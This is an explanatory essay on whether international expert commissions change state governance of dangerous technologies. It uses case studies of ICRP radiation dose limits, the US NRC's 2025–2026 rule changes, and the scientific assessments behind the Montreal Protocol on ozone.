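# Do independent international expert commissions change how states govern dangerous technologies?

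## What expert commissions are and how their influence is judged

An independent international commission is a temporary group of people from several countries who study one problem and publish advice on it for all states. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a sitting minister can join but does not speak for a government. Governments, UN agencies and private foundations have set up dozens of these groups since the late 1960s. Early ones dealt with subjects such as foreign aid and nuclear disarmament, and more recent ones with cyber operations, genome editing and military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

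An expert commission cannot pass a law, order an inspection or close a laboratory, so it can affect a dangerous technology only by influencing those who can. This makes its influence hard to measure. States sometimes act as a commission recommended, but they often had other reasons to act, and the idea may have been circulating before the commission first met.

### Commissions, standing bodies and assessment panels

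The most usable definition comes from *Commission Diplomacy* (2013) by Gareth Evans, a former foreign minister of Australia. Evans counts a body as a commission if it addresses a particular policy problem, often a very broad one, that is global rather than regional. Some government or organisation formally asks for the advice, but the advice is for the whole international community. The members come from many countries and sit as individuals, and the body has a limited life, most commonly two to three years. This definition excludes many bodies with "commission" in their names, such as the UN's Commission on the Status of Women, which is permanent, and the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, through which governments manage a fishery. It also excludes commissions of inquiry into a single past event.

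Evans's table lists 36 such bodies from 1960 to 2010, though he expects that it misses some. Of these, 12 dealt with security, 17 with development and 7 with governance. The format is fairly young, with one body reporting before 1980 and 22 between 2000 and 2009. Only five dealt mainly with disarmament or nuclear technology. So most general claims about commissions are based on foreign aid, public health, peacekeeping and UN reform, and may not apply to weapons that a handful of states hold and regard as vital.

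The word "expert" applies loosely to these commissions, because sponsors have mostly picked people who once held high office. They have done so partly because a temporary body has no time to build its own reputation and must rely on those of its members. Fred Tanner, a retired ambassador, notes in *Science-Politics Interplay in High-Level Panels* (International Institute for Peace, Vienna) that the 2004 UN panel on new security threats had no scholars among its members. A research director with a team of ten provided the scholarship.

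A standing expert body has no end date, so it can correct its earlier advice, which a disbanded commission cannot do. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, for example, has advised on radiation since 1928 and can lower an old dose limit when new evidence comes in. An assessment panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has a mandate from governments to summarise the evidence and usually does not recommend policy. In practice, these categories overlap. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as any formal effort to gather knowledge and publish it in a form that decision makers can use. This includes panels of government representatives and panels of individuals, some of which run for decades while others stop after one report.

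AI bodies mix the types even more freely. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI sit as individuals, as commission members do, but they have a mandate from governments to summarise evidence and must report every year. No single kind of body matches the panel, so a search for precedents has to cover all three.

### What counts as success

Evans distinguishes several things a commission might achieve. It might add to knowledge, as the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, which reported in 1997, did with ten books and more than thirty other reports and papers. It might raise the profile of a neglected problem, as the early commissions on foreign aid did. The strong form of this is agenda-setting, where governments come to believe they must discuss or decide a matter.

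A commission might also change the terms of a debate, by supplying an idea that lets opponents talk to each other or a norm (a shared expectation of how states should behave) that later arguments start from. Evans thinks this is perhaps the greatest contribution commissions can make. A commission might also have operational impact, which means it leads to a specific law, treaty, budget or practice. For instance, the panel on UN peacekeeping chaired by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi led to several changes in how the UN runs its missions.

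A commission can influence debate much more than it influences government budgets. The Pearson Commission of 1969 has a good claim to have originated the target that rich countries give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Governments everywhere now accept the target as at least an aspiration, but most donors have never met it.

Evans finds fewer clear cases of directly attributable action than one might expect. Two commissions under the economist Jeffrey Sachs produced a vast number of practical recommendations on health and poverty, and governments took up few of them. Evans therefore considers a commission justified if it made a substantial and lasting contribution on one or two of these counts. That seems a fair test of whether the money was well spent. It is too lenient for judging whether commissions change how states govern dangerous technologies, because a commission could pass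 by producing good research even if no state changed how it ran its arsenals or laboratories. For that question, knowledge and publicity matter mainly as steps towards a norm or a rule.

### Theories of how advice reaches policy

Political scientists have proposed several explanations of how a group of advisers' ideas come to influence how states act. Testing these explanations requires looking for different kinds of evidence.

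Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes the life cycle of a norm, which it defines as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. First, "norm entrepreneurs", working through organisations that give them access to officials and the press, try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the norm. If they succeed, other states follow in a "cascade", largely by imitation, because they feel pressure to conform or want to look legitimate. Eventually people stop arguing about the norm and take it for granted, though many norms never reach this stage.

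Persuasion rarely gives way to imitation before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and then some 48 more adopted it in twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink count 60 states supporting a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997 and 124 by that December. On this theory, a commission is a short-lived platform for norm entrepreneurs, and its influence should be judged by norm diffusion, the spread of a norm from its first advocates to other states, organisations and laws.

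But it also matters which states adopt a norm, not just how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain, which both made landmines, were plausibly critical to the ban, but the norm spread even though the United States stayed out. With nuclear weapons, it is hard to think of a possessor that would not be critical. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that they cannot specify in advance when a norm will tip, so their theory is better for describing a success afterwards than for identifying one early.

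Peter Haas was interested in expertise more than in moral persuasion. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some field who have four things in common:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
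- a policy aim that follows from the rest

Officials turn to specialists when they face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis or a failed policy. The specialists explain what causes what, and the officials use this to work out where their own state's interests lie. Some specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, which allows their influence to outlast their initial advice.

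Haas acknowledged that how far states follow experts still depends heavily on the distribution of power. He cites a study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, where expert agreement was possible only on matters at some distance from high politics. If that is right, an epistemic community should have more influence on policy about ozone-destroying chemicals than about nuclear arsenals. The evidence for the theory is narrow, though. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most of the research had covered only groups of scientists and single cases.

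A commission is usually not an epistemic community, because its members do not share the same beliefs about cause and effect. A sponsor may deliberately choose people who differ, such as a retired general and a disarmament campaigner. Individual members may well belong to an epistemic community and draw on it.

Mitchell, Clark and Cash (2006), in *Information and Influence*, argued that environmental assessments have influence when potential users find them salient, credible and legitimate. An assessment is salient if it bears on a choice the user faces, credible if the user believes the evidence and the people behind it, and legitimate if the user thinks the process was fair and took the user's concerns into account. These judgements vary by audience, so readers in Beijing may distrust a report that readers in Stockholm believe. Clark and colleagues point out that many scholars of international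 relations expect suspicion to be normal, because they think governments assume that others put out information to manipulate them. Efforts to strengthen one of the three qualities can also weaken another. For example, adding members nominated by governments may make a panel more legitimate to those governments but less credible to scientists.

In all of these accounts, a report needs a carrier to have influence, meaning a person, government or agency that takes its idea to where officials make decisions. Much of the work of judging influence is finding out whether a report had a carrier and who it was.

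### Telling influence from coincidence

Clark and colleagues began their research with a demanding definition of influence, under which an assessment has influence if governments and others adopt policies different from the ones they would have adopted otherwise. Every claim of influence therefore depends on what would probably have happened without the advice. Nobody can observe this, so investigators follow documents, people and decisions step by step, a method called process tracing. Haas called the techniques "straightforward but painstaking". An investigator establishes who the experts were and what they believed, follows what they did, and shows that they affected officials at particular dates. It is harder to identify the credible alternatives that dropped out because of the experts and to test rival explanations. Haas also wanted comparisons between countries where the experts were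 active and countries where they were not, and between the years before and after.

Borrowed wording is the easiest evidence of a commission's influence to find. If an odd phrase or an arbitrary number appears first in a report and then in a treaty, the drafters probably worked from the report. But the commission may have borrowed from others too. According to Evans, the Canadian government and many others had already persuaded people to accept the central idea of the 2003 Commission on Human Security.

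Acknowledged use is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. As Evans says, politicians do not always give credit where it is due, so a lack of acknowledgement proves little, and a minister who cites a report may only be citing it to support a decision that the cabinet took for other reasons. Timing is mostly useful for ruling claims out. A commission cannot be the source of a law that officials had finished drafting before it met, but if a law follows a report by six months, anything else that happened in those months may have led to it. Testimony helps most when it comes from the officials who made the decision or goes against the speaker's interest, since commissioners usually want the credit.

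A change in the terms of debate can also be seen in the excuses states make. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish whether a norm exists from whether states obey it, and they treat such excuses as evidence that it exists. When the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. An investigator can therefore find that a commission helped to establish a norm even if an important state keeps breaking it.

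In real cases, a commission's influence tends to be hard to separate from that of other events. A panel under Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a former president of Brazil, advised the UN in 2004 on its relations with civil society. Evans lists some of its recommendations among the few that had almost immediate effect, but attributes their adoption to the Indian Ocean tsunami of that December. A hypothetical case shows how a report's effect could be distinguished from a disaster's.

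Suppose that in March a commission recommends two rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses: technicians should test the air filters every 90 days, and the government should keep a public register of all such laboratories. In September a filter fails at a laboratory in one state's capital, and four workers fall ill. The following January that state passes a law containing both rules. The commission says its recommendations led to the law, while newspapers credit the accident. Any of the findings below would help decide which explanation is right.

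| What an investigator finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A ministry draft from June that already contains both rules and cites the report | The report had started the work before the accident |
| Minutes in which the finance minister blocks the draft in July and drops the objection in October | The accident removed the obstacle |
| The register in the final law, though nobody blamed the accident on the lack of one | The report shaped the content |
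| A national engineering standard, five years old, with the same 90-day test | The 90 days are no evidence for the report, since both texts could have copied the standard |
| Neighbouring states that received the same report, had no accident and passed no law | The report was not enough without a shock |
| Another state that had a similar accident a year before the report and passed a law on filters alone | An accident without the report yields a narrower law |

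If all of these turned up together, the accident would explain why the state legislated and why it did so in January, and the report would explain why the law includes the register. The report would get little credit for the filter test, which the state would probably have adopted from the engineering standard anyway. Asking what share of the law belongs to the report would be pointless, because the law as it stands needed both. It is more useful to conclude that the law would have covered only filters without the report and would have remained a draft without the accident.

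Historians of real commissions seldom have this much evidence. Cabinet papers stay closed for decades, and few states are comparable. For recent commissions, including every one that deals with AI, wording, timing and testimony may be the only evidence available.

### Why governments create commissions, and who writes about them

Sceptics doubt that governments want the advice. They see a commission as a way to put off a decision, or to lend respectability to one that the sponsor has already made. Tanner, who is sympathetic to such panels, similarly says that they let policymakers transfer responsibility to scientists and experts, and that the political context determines how much a panel can do. Evans replies that some sponsors do only want to be seen to be doing something, but that this is far more common in domestic politics, and that the main motive behind international commissions is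 concern for good policy. He offers no count of cases to support this, and he once assembled a commission for a sponsoring government himself. The question remains open, partly because, as Tanner notes, there is a considerable literature on domestic commissions and very little on international ones.

The sceptical view implies that the methods above can mistake endorsement for influence. A commission set up to endorse a settled policy will show every sign of having influenced it: the wording matches, the timing fits and the government thanks the members warmly. The only safeguard is to find out what the sponsor intended before the commission first met. A commission was used for delay if a decision was due and the government gave the commission's unfinished work as its reason for waiting.

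However, a sponsor's motive does not determine a commission's effect. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe set up a panel after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when the dispute had blocked the organization's decision-making. The panel's members could not agree on a common account, so their report gave three: one Western, one Russian and one from the states in between. Tanner nevertheless traces a formal dialogue among the member states to the panel's report and the outreach after it. The dialogue did not prevent the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

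A review in Policy Options quotes Edward Luck, a former head of the United Nations Association of the USA with long experience of such commissions, as finding that they have affected how people think about global issues more than they have affected specific policy choices. Many later writers would accept this view. The reviewer reasonably warned that if discussion has changed but practice has not, the facts don't justify optimism about commissions.

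Luck's essay appeared in the main scholarly collection on the subject, *International Commissions and the Power of Ideas* (Thakur, Cooper and English, 2005), published by the United Nations University Press. Ramesh Thakur, one of the editors, had served on the commission that proposed the "responsibility to protect", and Richard Goldstone, who chaired the commission on Kosovo, co-wrote the chapter about it. Evans, by his own count, took part in six of the commissions he assesses, assembling one, co-chairing two and sitting on three. Insiders like these wrote much of the literature. They know details that outsiders cannot reconstruct from the published reports, such as who telephoned whom, but they also have reputations to protect, so it makes sense to trust them more when they report a failure. Evans, for example, writes that the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, of which he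 was a member, had little or no discernible impact.

The choice of cases also probably makes commissions look more effective than they usually are. Evans's table lists 25 commissions that had reported by the end of 2004. The collection by Thakur and colleagues examines eight commissions in detail, including the most famous, while the more obscure ones have been studied far less.

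## Radiation dose limits and the International Commission on Radiological Protection

Most countries limit how much radiation a worker may receive, and most of them took their limits from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a standing body of specialists with no legal authority. Radiologists and physicists founded it in 1928 at the second International Congress of Radiology in Stockholm, when most workplace radiation came from X-rays and radium in hospitals. It took its present name in 1950 and expanded its work to uses of radiation outside medicine.

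ICRP set a numerical dose limit before most governments needed one. According to *History of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, an article in *Health Physics*, ICRP issued its first limit in 1934, roughly halved it in 1950 and later cut it again by a factor of about three. By then reactors and weapons plants employed many thousands of people, and officials writing rules for them could copy existing limits.

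The commission elects its own members for their expertise, not as representatives of their countries. Many have worked at national nuclear institutions. When the commission adopted the *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Publication 60, 1991), its chairman worked at Argentina's atomic energy commission and its vice-chairman at a French nuclear research centre. People in such posts could bring the advice they had helped to write into their own institutions.

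### What a dose limit measures

Radiation deposits energy in the body, and physicists measure this absorbed dose in grays (joules per kilogram). Some types of radiation do more harm than others for the same energy, so ICRP multiplies the absorbed dose by a factor for each type, such as 1 for X-rays and 20 for alpha particles. It then weights the dose to each organ by that organ's share of the total risk. Under the 1990 factors the lungs count for 0.12, so 10 millisieverts (mSv) to the lungs alone adds 1.2 mSv to a worker's "effective dose". This allows doses from inhaled dust and an external beam to be compared on one scale. A sievert is 1,000 mSv, and the rem, which American regulators use, is 10 mSv.

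High doses cause burns and other injuries that appear only above a threshold, so a low enough limit prevents them. For cancer, ICRP uses the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that the risk rises in proportion to the dose and that even the smallest dose carries some risk. In 1990 ICRP put the risk of fatal cancer for adult workers at 4 per cent per sievert. At that rate, 20 mSv adds a risk of 8 in 10,000, and 2 mSv adds a tenth of that.

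Nobody can check the model directly at doses this small. If 100,000 people each received 10 mSv, ICRP's coefficient for the general population, 5 per cent per sievert, would predict 50 extra deaths from cancer. But about 20,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily change that total by 100. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* quotes ICRP's position that studies of exposed people give the model considerable but not decisive support. Among the atomic-bomb survivors, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays (equal to 100 mSv for X-rays), and below that the data are too noisy to show whether this continues.

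If every dose carries some risk, a dose limit cannot separate safe exposure from unsafe. ICRP therefore has a second rule, that exposure below the limit should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The Health Council of the Netherlands (1994) explained that the rule applies to the size of individual doses, the number of people exposed and possible accidents, taking social and economic factors into account. A hospital that could halve its staff's doses by moving a screen should do so even if everyone is far below the limit, but it need not rebuild a wing to save a fraction of a millisievert.

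### How the 1990 limit became law

ICRP's Publication 26, of 1977, allowed workers 50 mSv a year. By 1990, longer follow-up of the atomic-bomb survivors and better estimates of their doses had led ICRP to more than triple its estimate of the cancer risk. Publication 60 kept 50 mSv as the maximum for any one year and added a limit of 100 mSv over five years. *International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, compares the two limits and shows that ICRP kept the newer one in its 2007 recommendations.

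The change affects workers whose doses are high for several years running. Here is a hypothetical record:

| Year | Dose (mSv) | Running total (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 75 |
| 3 | 20 | 95 |
| 4 | 15 | 110 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 |

This record is lawful under the 1977 limit because no year exceeds 50 mSv. Under the 1990 limit, the employer breaks the law in the fourth year, when the total passes 100 mSv. To comply, the employer would have had to limit the worker to 5 mSv that year and none the next. This would have reduced the worker's risk only slightly, from about 0.48 per cent to 0.40 per cent. The reduction is larger for someone who receives the full 50 mSv every year, whose five-year risk would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.40 per cent.

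ICRP's 1990 limit went first to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which put it into its 1996 Basic Safety Standards, co-sponsored by bodies including the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. These standards bind the IAEA's own operations and the projects it assists, but governments are otherwise free to ignore them. European states had less choice because the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear community, requires common standards for protecting workers and the public. In May 1996 the Council of the European Union adopted a Euratom directive with the same ceilings of 100 mSv in five years and 50 mSv in one, and gave member states four years to change their laws. Britain did so through its Ionising Radiations Regulations 1999, which took effect at the start of 2000, a little over nine years after ICRP adopted the recommendation.

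Officials changed some of ICRP's recommendations when writing them into law. The British regulations made 20 mSv in a calendar year the normal limit and five-year averaging the exception, and a 2013 Euratom directive did much the same. Outside Europe, a Chinese radiological-health journal printed *International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Lindell, Dunster and Valentin, 1999), an article on ICRP's history and procedures. The journal's editor recommended it as an aid to understanding China's new basic safety standards.

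### Why the United States kept the older limit

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear energy in the United States, adopted most of Publication 26 in May 1991, 14 years after ICRP issued it. The NRC had spent the 1980s revising its rules, and ICRP adopted Publication 60 only six months before the NRC finished. The NRC adopted ICRP's lower limit for the public, announced in 1985, but rejected Publication 60's new limit for workers, citing its regulatory experience.

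Bad timing may help explain the 1991 decision, but the NRC then had 25 years to revisit it. In 2008 its staff recommended aligning the rules with ICRP's latest advice. In 2012 the commissioners let the staff update the methods for calculating dose but refused to let them prepare a lower worker limit. When the staff asked for public comment in 2014, they received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the revision, largely because the writers doubted that the gain in safety was worth the cost. The NRC dropped the project in 2016. American delegates to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), a body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, had also asked other countries what it cost them to implement Publication 60.

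No treaty obliged the United States to adopt the ICRP's recommended dose limit. The country also had its own expert body, the congressionally chartered National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, whose recommendations from the 1990s were consistent with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limits.

The doubts about the benefit had some basis, because American workers rarely receive even a small fraction of 50 mSv a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes this to companies' efforts to manage doses, which generally follow the ALARA rule. So the United States could keep a high limit with little harm to its workers as long as the ALARA rule kept doses down.

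### The 2025 order and the 2026 proposal

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to rewrite its regulations. Trump wanted American nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. He directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) standard, and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which employers would not have to reduce exposure further. In the order he criticised the existing model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported.

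The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had rejected similar demands in 2021, when it denied three petitions filed in 2015. The petitions asked it to abandon the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and double the dose limit for workers, partly on the theory that low doses are good for people. The NRC noted that no authoritative scientific body supported that theory as a basis for regulation. It also defended ALARA as a requirement to take reasonable measures, not to reach the lowest possible dose.

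The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the linear no-threshold (LNT) model in the rule it proposed in July 2026. It found no alternative with scientific consensus behind it, and it cited a review of low-dose studies which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. The agency was under orders to reconsider the model and had a strong reason to report evidence against it, so its decision to keep the model is stronger support for LNT than any endorsement by ICRP.

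But the NRC reversed its position on ALARA and proposed removing it from its regulations entirely. It still stood by its 2021 description of the rule, but complained that companies and inspectors had come to treat every available reduction as compulsory, however small. In place of ALARA it proposed a "graded approach" in which fixed doses trigger particular duties, such as training above 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. Most of these duties already exist. Under planned guidance, a company could decline any measure that costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem it avoids. For example, it could leave out a $100,000 shield that would spare ten workers one rem each, because the shield would cost $10,000 per person-rem.

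NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that exposure standards were not changing, according to the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). The annual limit for workers would stay at 50 mSv, but under the proposal employers could also use the dose that a worker had not received in earlier years, up to 100 mSv in one year and 250 mSv in five. A worker who received 10 mSv in each of four years could lawfully receive 90 mSv in the fifth, which exceeds both the 1977 and 1990 limits. Existing American rules already allow a doubled dose in exceptional circumstances, but they require so much paperwork that no company has reported using this exception.

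The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, objected that this would harm workers. It estimated that 3 in 100 workers would get cancer from five years at the new maximum, and 1 in 20 from a 35-year career (Committee to Bridge the Gap, 2026). These figures are inconsistent, because seven five-year periods at the first rate would give about 1 in 5. ICRP's 1990 coefficient implies about one fatal cancer per 100 workers from the five years. Few workers would come near that maximum if companies kept their current practices, but the proposal would remove the rule behind those practices.

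The NRC says its graded approach satisfies the international duty to optimise protection. This is debatable, because the IAEA's glossary defines optimisation as finding the level of protection that makes exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The planned limit of 100 mSv in a single year is also twice what the IAEA's standards allow.

The expected savings are not large either. The NRC's draft analysis estimates them at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, plus benefits it could not quantify, such as faster development of new reactors. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the agency of confirming the science but bending to political pressure. In *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026), the America First Policy Institute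 wanted the agency to review LNT and the dose limits as well. McGuire reported for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear group, that it supported keeping LNT but had concerns about other parts of the proposal.

Trump's deadline for the final rule was 23 November 2026, but in September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed the rule for 17 February 2027. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, has already dropped ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable".

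### Objections to ICRP

ICRP's critics complain that a body whose members choose their successors can shut out dissent. ICRP responds in part that it consults outsiders. It adopted its current recommendations after eight years of discussion with scientists, regulators and users of radiation around the world (ICRP, 2007). Consultation lets outsiders be heard, but they still can't vote on who joins. Having governments elect the members would also have drawbacks, since states with large nuclear industries would probably want seats.

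A related complaint is that ICRP is too close to the people it advises. The employers of its 1990 leaders bear this out, and consulting users gives industry another way to influence it. But ICRP has repeatedly lowered its limits, which a captured body would be unlikely to do. It has since cut the limit for the lens of the eye from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* lists the new figure among ICRP's current recommendations. The NRC has kept the old limit. ICRP can be slow, though. At a meeting in Como in September 1987, it left the worker limit unchanged although new data from Japan already pointed to higher risks. Two months later, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board advised employers to keep workers to an average of 15 mSv a year.

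Critics attack ICRP's view of low doses from both directions. The European Committee on Radiation Risk, an informal group that grew out of a 1997 meeting held by the European Greens, argues that ICRP badly underestimates the harm from radioactive material inside the body. The American petitioners of 2015 thought it overestimated the harm from low doses in general. In ICRP's favor, official reviewers, including the NRC in 2021 and 2026, have re-examined the evidence and found no better model to regulate by.

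### Did states follow the experts?

Regulators might have wanted a common standard anyway and used ICRP to supply one. Much of the evidence fits this. Euratom's founders committed their states to common standards in 1957, decades before Publication 60. A shared limit helps companies that send workers across borders, and a minister can defend a number more easily if it comes from an international body. British advice from 1987 shows that at least one country was moving towards a lower limit before ICRP did.

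The IAEA and Euratom texts of 1996, and later Japanese law, almost certainly took their dose limit from ICRP. Publication 60, ICRP's recommendations of 1990, set the limit at 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year, and the later texts use the same formula. A wish for a common standard cannot explain this choice, because most states already shared the old limit of 50 mSv, and keeping it would have been cheaper. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had alarmed European voters, but it gave no reason to average doses over five years. Without Publication 60, Britain would probably have lowered its limit anyway, while countries with smaller national institutes might have stayed at 50 mSv for years longer.

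The American case shows how much depended on the regulators. They had the same publication and the same evidence about cancer as regulators elsewhere, but they declined the worker limit because they saw little benefit and no law required it. They have accepted ICRP's methods more readily than its limits. The July 2026 proposal would approve 13 ICRP publications for calculating doses, so that companies could use them without case-by-case permission.

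## Ozone and climate: two scientific assessments with different results

In 1988 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) helped create the expert panels that advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that year. Unlike ICRP, both report the evidence and leave governments to choose the limits. GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, reports in *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* that world production of ozone-destroying chemicals has since fallen by 98 per cent. By contrast, greenhouse gas emissions were 54 per cent higher in 2019 than in 1990, according to the IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation.

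The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy ozone because they are so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of them.

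### What each ozone report could have caused

| Date | Finding or report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | |
| March 1978 | | US agencies ban CFC propellants in spray cans |
| March 1985 | | States adopt the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | |
| 1986 | A large international assessment appears | DuPont accepts limits on world production |
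| September 1987 | | States sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the Northern Hemisphere | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| 1989 | The Protocol's own panels first report | |
| June 1990 | | The parties agree in London to end CFC production by 2000 |
| October 1991 | A UN assessment finds faster losses | DuPont brings its end date forward to 1996 |
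| November 1992 | | The parties bring the treaty's end date forward to 1996 |

International experts had little influence on the first restrictions. American regulators relied on the hypothesis and several national studies when they banned most CFC spray cans. The EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) dates the ban to March 1978. Canada and Sweden did much the same, according to a reader's summary (2011) of Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer*. Regulators chose spray cans because they thought them frivolous and easy to give up. They did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators, and the CFC market was growing again by the 1980s.

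The Vienna Convention committed states to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. *Nature* published the discovery of the ozone hole two months after the convention, according to a chronology from the University at Albany, so the discovery could not have led to the convention, though people often credit it.

The international assessment of 1985 and 1986 came early enough to influence the Montreal Protocol. About 150 scientists, working under the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and other bodies, reported that concentrations of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years. In September 1986 the main industry lobby and DuPont, the world's largest producer, said they would accept limits, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. They may have been responding to the assessment, but they may also have had a commercial motive. In June manufacturers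 had already suggested that safe substitutes were possible if the price was high enough, and a limit on CFCs was the obvious way to raise the price.

The assessment cannot explain the size of the cut the treaty required. In December 1986 the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent. By April 1987 some senior officials had forced this down to 50 per cent, the cut the Protocol required by 1998. That figure was a compromise between governments that wanted a near-total ban and others that wanted little more than a freeze, and no scientist had identified it as a safe level.

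The negotiators also had no proof of harm. Scientists had not settled what caused the ozone hole, and the negotiators set aside early signs of ozone loss elsewhere. They agreed to halve production of a profitable chemical largely because of predictions, which is strong evidence that they trusted the scientists.

### DuPont's three weeks

The clearest evidence that an ozone report changed a decision comes from a company, DuPont. On 22 February 1988 three American senators reminded DuPont that in the mid-1970s it had promised to stop making CFCs if anyone showed that they threatened health. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused to stop on 4 March. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group organised by NASA, announced that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. On 24 March DuPont said it would stop production. Heckert wrote to the senators that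 the panel's report was "important new information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

Very little else changed in those twenty days. DuPont had the same substitutes in development, the same competitors and the same treaty to comply with. The report therefore almost certainly explains the timing.

It is less clear why the report persuaded Heckert. He may have believed the science, or he may have expected governments to tighten the law and wanted DuPont to be ready. DuPont led the search for substitutes in a market worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Falkner (2005) treats business interests that favour regulation as key to effective environmental agreements. But DuPont was taking a risk, because substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away and foreign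 companies were developing their own. At first DuPont gave no date for stopping. Commercial interest explains why DuPont could change its mind, but it had the same interest on 4 March, when it refused.

Officials also used the panel's report. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, cited it when he said for the first time that states must go beyond the Protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). In May 1989 governments meeting in Helsinki declared that CFC production should end by 2000. The Protocol's own panels had not yet reported, so the date cannot have come from them. They later told the parties that man-made chlorine and bromine compounds were primarily responsible for the ozone hole (UNEP, 1989). The London meeting of 1990 then made the Helsinki date binding.

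### How the Protocol's panels feed into its revisions

The Protocol requires its parties to review the controls at least every four years, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. UNEP set up four panels in 1988, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. *Assessment Panels*, a page from the treaty's early archive, records that the parties approved them in 1989. The technology and economics panels merged in 1990, leaving the three that still report.

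When a panel finds that faster cuts are necessary or possible, the parties can tighten the schedule for any chemical already in the treaty. They try for consensus, but a qualified majority can decide. This "adjustment" binds every party after six months, without ratification. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment that each state must ratify. Governments know in advance when they will have to respond to new findings.

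In October 1991 UNEP and the WMO reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that DuPont responded by moving its phase-out dates forward by three to five years, to 1994 for halons (bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers) and 1996 for CFCs. A year later the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted 1996 for CFCs in developed countries. The Clinton White House, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the assessment panels' influence, later credited them with a key role in negotiating the amendments.

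### Why industry engineers sit on the technology panel

The panel on technology works differently from most scientific committees, as *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Parson, 2002) describes. The panel's organisers decided that most of the people who knew how to replace CFCs worked for companies that used them, so they set up a separate group for each use, such as refrigeration or solvents, and filled it mainly with engineers from those companies. Until 1990 they excluded CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction.

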